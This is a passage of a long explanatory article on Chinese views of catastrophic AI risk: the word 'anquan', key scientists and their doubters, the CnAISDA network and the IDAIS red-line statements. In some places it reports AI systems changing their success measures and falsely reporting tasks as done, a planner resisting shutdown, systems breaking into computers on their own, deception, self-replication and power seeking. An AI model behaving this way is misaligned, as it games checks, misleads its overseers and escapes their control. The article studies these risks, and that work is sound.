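# Chinese and other non-Western positions on catastrophic AI risk

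## The American and British camps, and the Chinese words for AI safety

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI systems, or people using them, do harm on the scale of a whole society or larger. American and British scientists, philosophers and company heads were arguing about it in public well before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Commentators now sort them into a few camps by their views on how dangerous AI is and what to do about it, which tend to go together. Scientists, officials and companies in China, the main competitor of the United States in advanced AI, have also taken positions on this risk, as have governments and researchers elsewhere in Asia, in Africa and in Latin America. Most of them had no part in the argument that produced the camps, and much of the Chinese discussion centers on the word *anquan*, which has no single English equivalent.

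### Basic terms

Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that threatens human survival or humanity's long-term future. An engineered epidemic that killed fifty million people would be catastrophic but not existential. Writers draw the line in different places. *VET* (Morris, 2026), a study of how American media talk about AI, uses "existential" only for literal extinction and "catastrophic" for harm to large numbers of people, often through misuse, such as advanced weapons or serious cybercrime.

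Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Many people expect AGI to lead to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then produce better ones still. The statistician I. J. Good described such an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. Morris notes that the leading laboratories now openly pursue recursive self-improvement by building tools that write code and do AI research.

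Loss of control (失控, *shikong*) is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Most writers who fear it are thinking of a misaligned system, one that acts against the intentions of its developer or user. In principle, people could also lose control of a system that is not superintelligent.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone may download, run and modify. Its developer cannot recall the copies, and a skilled user can remove the safeguards. People who fear misuse or loss of control therefore tend to dislike open weights, while those who fear monopoly tend to favor them.

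### The four camps

Morris sorts the American positions by whether a speaker thinks AI is good or bad, how well they think it works, and how fast they expect it to advance and spread. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) instead takes one manifesto-like text for each of three groups and compares what the writers wanted from government. The two lists overlap, and together they give the usual four camps.

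Those who fear catastrophe expect machines far more capable than people and think that nobody knows how to keep such machines harmless. The best known of them is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Nate Soares. They argue that a superintelligent system would develop its own goals, could defeat anyone who stood in its way, and would be too complex to control. Yudkowsky thinks disaster is almost certain. Others are less sure. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for early work on neural networks, has at various times put the chance at 10%, 20% and 50%. Members of this camp typically demand, as MIRI does, an internationally coordinated halt to the development of such systems or, failing that, very strict regulation, with an "off switch" that governments could use.

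The AI ethics critics start from harm that people already suffer, such as biased decisions, surveillance and badly paid labour. Oldenburg and Papyshev's example is the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded. Its researchers want the communities that a system affects to have a say in it and to be free to refuse it, even if engineers could make it work. The camp typically demands regulation of present uses, and Oldenburg and Papyshev see its influence in the European Union's AI Act. Some critics, such as the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna in *The AI Con* (2025), also argue that AI systems are much less clever than their makers pretend. Morris makes this low opinion of AI part of the camp's definition and calls the position "AI Denial". That label is too narrow, since a person can want face recognition banned precisely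 because they think it works very well.

Accelerationists believe that AI will make people richer and healthier and that the real danger is delay. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote their manifesto in 2023. He argues that everything good comes from growth, that more technology can solve any material problem, and that entrepreneurs move society forward while regulators hold it back. He wants governments to leave developers alone. Accelerationists also argue that regulation helps rival countries, especially China.

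The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote the founding text of the normal-technology view, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They expect AI to change economies over decades, as electricity did. They base this on the distinction between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people and organisations to use those products well. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first power station, electric dynamos hardly showed in the productivity figures, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and way of working before electricity made them much more productive. They expect hospitals and law firms to need similar changes to use AI well, so even very fast progress in methods would not bring a sudden upheaval. The journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*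 (2026), presents the essay as a reply to both "boosters and doomers".

Narayanan and Kapoor do not dismiss catastrophe. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that nobody knows yet whether the true risk is zero and that further research could settle it, as measurements settled whether the asteroid YR4 would hit the earth. Their policy is resilience, which means hardening infrastructure, improving defences against hackers, and making powerful AI more widely available. They reject "nonproliferation", the attempt to keep powerful models in a few hands. Morris objects that AI has solved long-standing problems in mathematics, and that Anthropic held back its Mythos model in 2026 because it found so many critical software flaws. The mathematical results do little to weaken an argument about adoption, but the hacking ability weakens it more, because attackers can use AI without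 waiting for institutions such as hospitals to reorganise.

### Four assumptions behind the map

People who sort opinion into these camps take four things for granted, mostly without saying so.

1. Positions belong to individuals and groups who argue in public. To learn what a camp thinks, one reads its manifestos, books and open letters.
2. How dangerous you think AI is predicts how fast you want it built. The frightened want to slow down and the hopeful want to speed up.
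3. Concern for present harms competes with concern for future catastrophe. Attention and money that go to one are lost to the other.
4. The danger lies in the technology more than in who owns it. A superintelligence that nobody can control is no safer for having a well-meaning owner.

These assumptions have exceptions even in the United States. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and all three companies kept building frontier models. Against the assumption that worries about AI compete with each other, Morris cites work by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, who found that stories of AI doom make people more afraid of extinction without making them less concerned about other AI risks. The fourth assumption fits Yudkowsky far better than it fits DAIR, or Narayanan and Kapoor, who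 worry most about "people using AI for their own ends". The map is still useful as a rough guide to an American quarrel. Morris claims no more for it than that, and remarks that attitudes in China and in parts of the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) are "quite different".

### One word for safety and security

English speakers can say "safety" when they mean accidents and "security" when they mean attacks, but Chinese speakers normally say *anquan* (安全) for both. In *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), Xingyu Zhao, a cybersecurity scholar at Wuhan University, distinguishes the two by the direction of harm. Safety means that a system does not harm its surroundings, and security means that threats in the surroundings do not harm the system. Zhao opens with an example from February 2025, when the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the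 AI Security Institute to mark a turn towards national security and crime. Both names have the same customary Chinese translation.

Zhao says that Chinese engineers understand the difference between safety and security but have no easy way to write it down, so information gets lost. Suppose a carmaker's engineers show that their self-driving system has a remedy for every hazard they have identified. An attacker then gets past the check on software updates and installs one that changes how the car perceives the road. This security failure invalidates the argument that the car is safe. If the papers under review describe both matters as "*anquan* problems", reviewers may ask whether the engineers listed enough hazards but never ask for evidence about the updates. Zhao wants scholars to translate "security" as *anbao* (安保), which people already use for guarding staff and buildings, but accepts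 that existing laws and standards will keep their names.

Senior Chinese leaders have for years repeated the sentence 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控, which can be correctly translated as either "Ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable" or "Ensure that AI is secure, reliable and controllable". An English reader will take the first to mean machines that do no harm and that people can stop, and the second to mean a country that controls its own technology and that no hacker or foreign supplier can cripple. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, writes "safe/secure" and judges from the context that the leaders long had national security and sovereign control in mind. *AI Safety in China #23* uses the same slash in translating the Cybersecurity Law, which China revised in October 2025 to promise "safety/security oversight" of AI.

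Official English texts do not settle whether *anquan* means "safety" or "security". *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that President Xi Jinping called in July 2026 for AI that is "secure and controllable" and "always under human control". In the same passage, Xi warns other countries against overstretching the idea of national security in AI, where the word for "security" is also *anquan*.

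The standards committee that wrote China's basic rules for chatbots and other generative AI gave them the English title "Basic security requirements". But translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) changed "security" to "safety", both in the technical document of 2024, CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, and in the national standard that followed, CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The translators explained that the drafters deal mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems and much less with deliberate abuse or sabotage.

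Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and official language, concludes that Westerners who see "AI safety" at the head of a Chinese document should not assume that the people who wrote it share their fears. Colville found that the 2025 standards list 31 risks, headed by violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. In one set of sample questions, a chatbot fails if it does not treat Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity.

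Hellström explains in *Security*, an entry in the same group's dictionary of Party language, that state security (国家安全, *guojia anquan*) includes the Communist Party's hold on power, and that the Party regards threats to it as existential. An official can therefore speak of an existential threat without meaning human extinction. Ordinary speakers use *anquan* even more loosely. Nyman, a scholar of Chinese security politics, notes that in daily life it often concerns crime and overlaps in meaning with "stability".

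Colville's warning is sound for rules about chatbots, but it does not show that *anquan* always means censorship. The context often makes the meaning clear. When the Party's leaders called in July 2024 for a system to oversee AI *anquan*, they listed it with food and drug safety, disaster relief and biological hazards, and dealt with online content in another section. Sheehan infers that they meant large-scale dangers to the public, but does not infer which ones.

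### Development and *anquan*

Chinese officials seldom discuss *anquan* in AI without also mentioning development. The set phrase is *tongchou fazhan he anquan* (统筹发展和安全), which English versions translate as "balancing", "coordinating" or "integrating" the two. Xi made it part of his national security doctrine in 2014. It entered economic planning in the later 2010s, and the Party's Central Committee endorsed it as part of development policy in October 2020. Li and Wu report in *Strengthening Security Through Development and Seeking Development Amidst Security* that the Party has since made it a fundamental principle of the five-year plan that began in 2026.

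The fullest official explanation is in a manual that the Party sent to its committees across the country in 2022. The Center for Strategic Translation has published one chapter in English, with an introduction, as *Uphold the Integration of Development and Security*. The manual compares development and *anquan* to a pair of wings, or the two wheels of a cart. Its intended readers were local officials whose superiors had long judged them by economic growth. These officials now had to learn that growth was still essential but no longer enough.

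Development can itself serve *anquan*, so reading this as a trade-off between speed and safety, as a foreign reader probably will, is half right at best. Sheehan quotes a saying that Chinese scholars and policy advisers like to use: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." The manual lists dependence on other countries among the dangers to *anquan*, and describes the points at which foreign powers could cut Chinese firms off from technology as the economy's Achilles' heel. On this reasoning, an official serves *anquan* by paying for Chinese chips and models as well as by making developers test those models for dangerous behaviour.

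An official can therefore cite the formula to support either a subsidy or a restriction, and the words alone do not show whether development or security matters more. In TC260's 2024 *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, the principles begin with "equal emphasis on development and security", followed immediately by "Prioritize the innovative development of AI". In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) judged that China was giving development more weight in both practice and rhetoric.

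### The main Chinese bodies

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first register it with the CAC and meet its standards.

TC260 (National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity) works under the CAC and writes many of China's technical standards for AI. Companies, universities and state institutes sit on its drafting groups. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu helped write the 2024 rules for generative AI. TC260 also issues the AI Safety Governance Framework, the official catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures, with editions in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The framework is not binding by itself, but Sheehan and Singer point out that the committee began planning standards based on the first edition within four months of its release.

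*Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth") is the Central Committee's journal of theory. It prints leaders' speeches and essays by officials and approved scholars. An article there is good evidence of what people are allowed to say inside the Party, but weaker evidence of what the government will do.

The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), held every year in Shanghai with government backing, is China's most prominent AI gathering. Companies, scientists and officials all speak there. In July 2026 Xi gave the opening speech, and the guests included foreign heads of state and government.

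## Chinese scientists who warn of catastrophe and those who doubt it

In July 2017, two months after the program AlphaGo beat the Chinese Go champion Ke Jie 3–0, two humanities scholars and two natural scientists debated in Shanghai whether AI research needed an ethical brake. The newspaper Wenhui Bao printed the exchange as *人工智能：边原创冲刺边伦理“刹车”* (文汇报, 2017). Wei Hui, one of the scientists, thought that people badly underestimate how complex human intelligence is, and that researchers discover this only when they try to imitate it.

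Someone then asked about the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had just told a Beijing audience that inorganic beings would gradually put an end to organic ones. Yu Hai, one of the humanities scholars, replied in Wenhui Bao that Harari himself grants machines intelligence but not consciousness, and that without consciousness they could not put an end to organic beings. Yu would not guess whether engineers might one day give machines a mind, but he trusted future people not to let their own creation destroy them.

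Chinese writers still argue about whether a machine must be conscious to be dangerous, and the worried scientists disagree about it among themselves.

### Early warnings

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) dates the first concern about catastrophe among Chinese technical experts to the late 2010s. In 2019 Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now runs a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, led the drafting of principles that included "safe/secure and controllable" AI.

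The historian of science Wang Yanyu was more explicit in August 2020. Wang treated strong AI as a major future danger in *人工智能风险研究* (王, 2020), a paper in a Chinese engineering journal, and doubted that existing controls could contain it. Wang argued that ethical rules are not binding, companies do not police themselves, terrorists may get hold of the technology, and researchers treat no area as off limits. Wang proposed a new academic field devoted to AI risk.

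In 2021 Gao Wen, the head of a large AI laboratory, co-wrote a technical paper on the risks of AGI and the measures needed to control it. Sheehan counts it among the notable early examples of such work in a 2024 article for the Carnegie Endowment. Also in 2021, an advisory committee led by the policy scholar Xue Lan asked developers to keep AI under human control at all times, in ethical norms it published for the Ministry of Science and Technology.

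### What they fear

Andrew Yao (姚期智) returned from the United States in 2004 to teach at Tsinghua and is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computer science. At WAIC in July 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than people. Singer and colleagues quote him as adding that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". He thought either the machines or malicious people using them could cause the destruction. In June 2025, he predicted that models would deceive people once they became intelligent enough. That remark appears in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI wants a halt to advanced AI development, so it has reason to pick the most alarming quotations.

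Yao gave a more technical reason in July 2025. *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025) reports him saying that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design. Computer scientists can prove that a sorting program will put any list in order, but nobody can prove anything comparable about how a large language model will behave. Yao nevertheless expects people to live better with AI if governments get safety right. He has put much of his own effort into the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings of Chinese and Western scientists that he helps convene.

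Zheng Nanning (郑南宁), a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025 and spoke at WAIC three months later. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based group that follows and promotes AI safety work in China, summarised the speech in its *Special Edition* (2025). Zheng said that AI already shows some capacity to improve itself, and that once it runs its own training, it will develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He also warned that companies and countries that rush AI into use may gain a temporary advantage but will find it harder to explain and oversee what their systems do.

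Concordia AI knew of no earlier public remarks by Zheng about such risks. Despite its timing, the speech is not evidence that the Politburo heard the same warning in April. The warning took up one slide in a talk mostly about how AI will come to understand goals and make its own plans.

Xue Lan (薛澜) heads Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance and advises the State Council, China's cabinet. In August 2026 he discussed recursive self-improvement on a Shanghai television channel with an editor from the news group Yicai, which published a summary titled *AI狂飙，如何踩住“刹车”？* (第一财经, 2026). According to the summary, people know exactly what nuclear weapons do, but AI contains enormous unknowns, and a system that evolves by itself could cross a critical line after which nobody could control it. Xue suggested technical red lines modelled on the international rules against nuclear proliferation.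 One difficulty with this proposal is that nuclear inspectors know what to count, but nobody yet knows which measurement would show that a self-improving system was close to the critical line.

Xue was still fairly hopeful. He recalled that Samsung, Intel and other rival chipmakers did basic research together in the 1990s and then competed on products, and he thought AI companies could agree on safety standards in the same way.

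The cybersecurity academician Fang Binxing (方滨兴), best known as the architect of China's internet filters, argues that a system needs no consciousness to treat human intervention as an obstacle. A system cannot finish its task if someone switches it off, so a good enough planner has a reason to prevent the shutdown.

An expert gave the Chinese public a similar explanation in September 2026, after reports that AI systems had broken into computers on their own initiative. The expert told the state broadcaster's website that the systems had not become self-aware, the Guangzhou newspaper Yangcheng Evening News reported in *AI失控不代表其产生自主意识* (羊城晚报, 2026). The expert said that researchers had given a model a task, and the model had planned its own steps and carried them out. This was apparently meant to calm people, but it also implies that an ordinary instruction was enough to lead to a break-in.

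Zeng Yi (曾毅), a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who builds AI modelled on the brain, told the United Nations Security Council in July 2023 that AI poses a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. He said the short-term risk exists because people have not found a way to stop AI from exploiting human weaknesses, and the long-term risk because nobody has given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect humankind. In 2024 he added that a superintelligence might see people as people see ants.

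In his undated lecture slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng also warns of AI that evolves by itself, which might change its own goals or destroy people before they notice. He wants to prevent this by building machines that care about others. He borrows from Wang Yangming, a Ming dynasty philosopher who taught that people know good and evil innately. In Zeng's plan, a machine would first perceive itself, then distinguish itself from others, then feel empathy and finally act altruistically. His group has worked on the first steps, such as a robot that recognises itself in a mirror, but this work is still very far from a moral superintelligence.

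Yao, Zheng, Xue and Zeng do not give a percentage chance of disaster in these speeches and interviews, unlike Geoffrey Hinton, and they do not say when it might happen. Yao thinks AGI is arriving faster than people anticipated. Zeng told the Security Council that it may take decades to give a superintelligence reasons to protect people, but he was estimating how long a solution might take.

### Zeng Yi in the *People's Daily*

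On 9 January 2026 the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, printed *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence") (人民日报, 2026), an exchange between Zeng and the paper's commentator Peng Fei. China Daily published excerpts in English a month later in *Superintelligence development* (2026). The exchange was prompted by an October 2025 open letter that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it.

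Zeng regards AGI as a tool but superintelligence as something like a living being. He expects a superintelligence to become conscious and to think in ways that people cannot follow. It might turn out "superaltruistic" or "super-malevolent". Even a small difference between its goals and human values could end in catastrophe, because its abilities would magnify the difference.

Zeng says developers can deal with disinformation and leaks of private data by repeatedly attacking their own models, repairing them and testing them again. He does not think this will work for superintelligence, and he does not trust reinforcement learning from human feedback either. In that method, the usual one for shaping a model's behaviour, people rate the model's answers and training pushes it towards the answers they prefer. Zeng thinks a superintelligence would have to develop its own empathy and moral intuition.

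Zeng's reliance on machine empathy is the weakest part of his case. If people cannot understand what a superintelligence thinks, they cannot check whether its empathy is real, and Yao already expects much simpler models to deceive their users. Zeng may have seen the problem, since he also asks for safeguards that do not depend on a machine's virtue. He wants safety to come first even when it reduces performance. He also wants an effective international institution and special restraint from the countries with the most advanced AI. He observes that although one country could build the first superintelligence alone, it would need other countries to make it safe for everyone.

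He ends by saying it is better to slow down a bit and lay a solid foundation. This is milder than the letter's prohibition, but still striking in the newspaper of a Party that wants AI to drive economic growth.

### Who signed what

Zeng signed the open letter of March 2023 that asked laboratories to pause giant AI experiments. Two months later, he and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk. Zhang Ya-Qin (张亚勤), a former president of the search company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua, signed it too. Zhang was later a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*, which the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio led, and Zeng sat on its advisory panel.

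Yao and Xue helped write a May 2024 article in *Science* that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". They have also signed IDAIS statements. China Daily mentions scientists' support for the October 2025 letter calling for a ban on superintelligence but names no Chinese signatories, so Zeng's interview shows only sympathy with the letter.

The same few people appear again and again on these lists. Adding up signatures would make the group look much larger than it is.

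### The doubters

Many Chinese scientists think that language models do not understand anything. Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, says in China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026) that the models mainly calculate the most probable output and lack genuine perception. But Wu was explaining how to reduce the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, and as the headline suggests, he does not find this lack of perception reassuring.

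Ma Xingjun, who studies AI safety at Fudan University in Shanghai, is in a similar position. He told the journalist Zhang Jing, in *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？* (张, 2026), that AI is essentially a tool and that talk of an AI doomsday is exaggerated. Yet his experiments with self-improving AI worry him. A system would sometimes report that it had finished a task when it had instead changed the measure of success. When its code and reports grew too long for people to check, they could only ask the AI, without knowing whether to believe the answer. Ma is now looking for a safe form of recursive self-improvement. He says most safety work deals with 9,999 cases in 10,000, and the remaining case may do serious damage.

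The science writer Fang Zhouzi is more scornful of doomsday predictions. He writes in *人工智能的危险究竟会有多大？* (Fang, 2026) that anyone who expects a superintelligence to exterminate humanity has seen too much science fiction, because present AI has no real intelligence. But he also says that AI which programs itself without human intervention could escape control and cause a major disaster, and that this is becoming more likely. Wu, Ma and Fang Zhouzi all have a low opinion of AI's intelligence but still worry about control.

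Others think the talk of superintelligence is itself the problem. Xu Yingjin, a philosopher at Fudan, argues in *阐释的偏差* (徐) that science fiction films give the public needless hope and panic, since real AI lacks the powers of film robots. Xu's colleague Yang Qingfeng disagrees with scholars who call superintelligence a new sales pitch or a form of entertainment. In *超级智能与存在论难题的破解* (杨, 2026), Yang grants that media stories about superintelligence can do harm, but thinks dwelling on this distracts philosophers from what such a machine would mean.

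Marxist philosophers make the argument from principle. The most prominent is Wang Weiguang, a member of the Standing Committee of China's top political advisory body, whose 2026 essay appears in English in Cowhig (2026), *Limitations of AI 'Intelligence' and Marxist Philosophy*. He argues that human thought is a product of social life and historical practice. A person learns to think by working, living among others and inheriting a culture, and is aware of doing so. Because a machine does none of this, he thinks it can hardly replace human thought altogether, though it will keep getting closer to the functions of the brain. He concludes that humanity, since it can create AI, "will surely also be capable of controlling it".

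The conclusion does not follow. Wang Weiguang himself accepts that AI can greatly surpass human thought and take over more and more of the work of thinking. If a system plans better than its operators, its lack of participation in social practice does not make it easier to stop, and people have often failed to control things they made.

Other Marxists think the danger comes from society. Yuan Wei of Sun Yat-sen University argues in *人工智能：统治人类还是服务人类？* (Yuan) that both the benefits and the risks of AI come from its use, which ultimately depends on the mode of production. Liu Fangxi of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences makes a related argument in *自动社会机械大脑* (刘, 2025). Liu argues that the steam engine applied scientific knowledge in place of individual skill and that the computer now generates such social knowledge automatically, so machine intelligence is still human intelligence in a collective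 form. Liu thinks treating machine intelligence as an alien force is a philosophical mistake.

Yuan and Liu make a fair point about where AI comes from and who profits from it. Their argument is weaker against Zheng's fear, because a society that owned its AI collectively could still lose track of a system that retrained itself.

Not all Chinese philosophers believe that AI is limited in principle. In *从单智慧体社会到多智慧体社会*, Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun of Xiamen University argue that AI's bottlenecks can be solved and that a machine could in theory be conscious. Much like Zeng, they hope that people and such machines could live together in harmony.

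Some doubters question only how soon catastrophe might come. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepts that people might lose control of AGI but gives the risk medium-to-low priority because it considers this unlikely to happen soon. Such a judgement can quickly become outdated. Zhang Jing's article quotes a September 2026 warning from OpenAI that people could lose effective control of AI development if recursive self-improvement proceeds without enough caution.

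### How the worried scientists built CnAISDA

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of other countries. Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023 at the Bletchley Park summit, to which Britain had invited China. Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people, describe how a small group of Chinese experts then set out to get China an institute of its own.

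The American physicist Max Tegmark publicly raised the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute in June 2024, at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and several Chinese panellists were enthusiastic. Some took the Party leaders' call that July for oversight of AI *anquan* as encouragement. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up institutes, and websites appeared that claimed to represent China's AI safety institute. Zeng had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, and in September he showed a slide at the United Nations with the name of a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

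CnAISDA is a network, so the government did not have to choose one institution over the others. It includes Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research bodies under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Tsinghua is its centre and supplies its address and telephone number. Yao, Xue and Zeng are among its leading figures, and Fu Ying has been its public champion.

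The association was launched in February 2025. Singer and colleagues place the public launch at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit that month, as does Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter covering January to March. MIRI gives June 2025, which cannot be right, because Fu Ying announced the association in the *South China Morning Post* on 12 February. MIRI may have confused the launch with the article by Singer and colleagues, which it cites and which came out on 16 June. The association's exact legal status is less clear, so "launched" is safer than "founded".

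CnAISDA was far weaker than the British institute it was modelled on, which started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. In mid-2025 CnAISDA seemed to have no staff, researchers or budget of its own, and it did not test models, though some of its members did. Its main job was to represent China abroad. In July 2025 it organised the first main session on AI safety at WAIC, where Huo Fupeng, an official of China's economic planning commission, confirmed that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government".

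Singer and colleagues think that the scientists were genuinely worried, while the government mostly wanted to be included in international discussions. This seems the most likely reading, since it would explain why the government gave the scientists a platform but no power over Chinese companies.

### Are the warnings courtesies to foreigners?

A sceptic could argue that Chinese scientists give these warnings to please Western audiences. They publish in Western journals, attend Western conferences and know what their hosts like to hear, and they risk little by signing a sentence about extinction. The way CnAISDA presents itself gives some support to this view. In mid-2025 its website was only in English, and its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

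Zeng gives the same warnings when he addresses other Chinese in Chinese, which suggests that they are not only courtesies to foreigners. In July 2026 he repeated his Security Council warning almost word for word at the World Peace Forum in Beijing. The Chinese news site Guancha put it in its headline, *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (观察者网, 2026), "The risk of AI replacing humans and causing human extinction has always existed". Zeng added that nobody can ever build a mathematically safe AI, and that people should therefore never let AI make decisions for them. Foreigners attend that forum, but the *People's Daily* is hardly aimed at them.

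Xue also spoke about uncontrollable self-improvement on Chinese evening television. CnAISDA's launch document calls for early warning of AI systems that pose "catastrophic or existential risks" to humans. The Chinese text uses the same two adjectives (灾难性或生存性).

Yao's position is less certain. He made his remark about elimination at a conference with many foreign guests, and he sounded much milder in his interview with Yicai a year later.

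Some of the Chinese-language warnings come from people outside this international circle. Wang Yanyu wrote about strong AI more than two years before ChatGPT was released. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (翁, 2025), Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, asks how China should prevent an AI "Chernobyl". Weng proposes safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems. In July 2026 Yang Qingfeng and a team at Fudan University published *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (杨, 陈 and colleagues, 2026), a report on the risks of superintelligence with advisers from several other universities and research institutes.

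So courtesy does not explain the warnings from Zeng and Xue, at least. Publishing in Chinese does not prove deep conviction, though. The *People's Daily* prints what its editors find useful, and Zeng's exchange there includes praise for China's proposals on world governance. Better evidence is that some of these people have spent years on the problem. Zeng directs a Beijing institute that appears to test Chinese models for safety, and Ma researches how AI can improve itself safely.

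The sceptic has a stronger case about numbers and influence. Singer and colleagues call the group "small but powerful" and its position a minority one in Chinese AI policy. More than a year later, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that regulators were still occupied mainly with political content and judged that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to gain support. Xi had just used the phrase "loss of control" in his speech at the same conference, but contributors to DigiChina's *Forum: Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* could not tell whether he meant the same thing by it as the scientists do.

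## The International Dialogues on AI Safety, 2023 to 2026

Chinese scientists have issued many of their warnings jointly with Western colleagues, mainly through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Participants met five times between October 2023 and April 2026 and signed a statement each time. Because both Chinese and Western scientists signed the statements, they are good evidence of what worried scientists on both sides agree on.

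### How the dialogues work

Four computer scientists founded the dialogues: Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Yao and Bengio have each won the Turing Award, and Zhang founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR).

The Safe AI Forum, which Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk co-founded, organises the meetings. It began as a project of the research group FAR.AI and became an independent non-profit in 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). IDAIS says that the forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. American philanthropists fund much of its work. Good Ventures lists two grants totalling $1,167,513, which Open Philanthropy recommended out of concern about advanced AI. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records another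 $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026.

Heide had also studied how such meetings succeed. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) drew on research about track II diplomacy, in which people without government office talk about problems that their governments find hard to discuss. The paper described such dialogues as a promising way to reduce large-scale risks from AI.

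Each meeting lasts two to four days. Participants discuss the risks and possible rules, then write a consensus statement. The Venice statement drew on sessions about early-warning thresholds, AI safety institutes and verification. In Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, participants then presented the statement to officials or other policymakers. IDAIS does not say who writes the first draft or how the group settles disagreements.

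### Oxford, October 2023

The group first met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, and released its statement on 31 October 2023, just before the British government's summit at Bletchley Park. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the text in English and Chinese. Four of the 19 signatories worked in China: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Zhang Hongjiang, then chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI).

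The signatories first warned that people could easily get round the safety filters on existing models, and that such models might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. They also saw a serious risk that future systems would escape human control altogether, and thought that even obedient systems could weaken existing institutions. In the English version, they concluded that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The Chinese version is slightly stronger, with 将 ("will") in place of "may".

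The signatories wanted governments to register every model above a certain level of ability, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres. They also wanted outside auditors to check frontier model developers, and the developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budget on safety.

They also asked for red lines, but did not yet say what these should be. If a system crossed one, people would have to shut it down at once, along with all its copies. Developers would have to satisfy regulators, both during training and before release, that their systems would not cross these lines. The shutdown requirement would be very hard to meet for open-weight models, because nobody can recall their copies.

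### Beijing, March 2024

BAAI co-hosted the second meeting, on 10 and 11 March 2024. Thirteen of the 24 signatories came from Chinese institutions and companies. They recalled that scientists and governments had helped to avert nuclear war in the depths of the Cold War, and proposed five red lines, set out in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

1. Autonomous replication or improvement. An AI system must not have the ability to copy itself or make itself better unless people expressly agree and help. The same applies to building a new system that is at least as capable. People cannot easily switch off a system that can copy itself to other computers, and a system that has improved itself is no longer the one they tested.
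2. Power seeking. No AI system should act to increase its power and influence unduly. Money, computing power and access to other systems help with almost any task, so a good planner may try to get them even if nobody has told it to.
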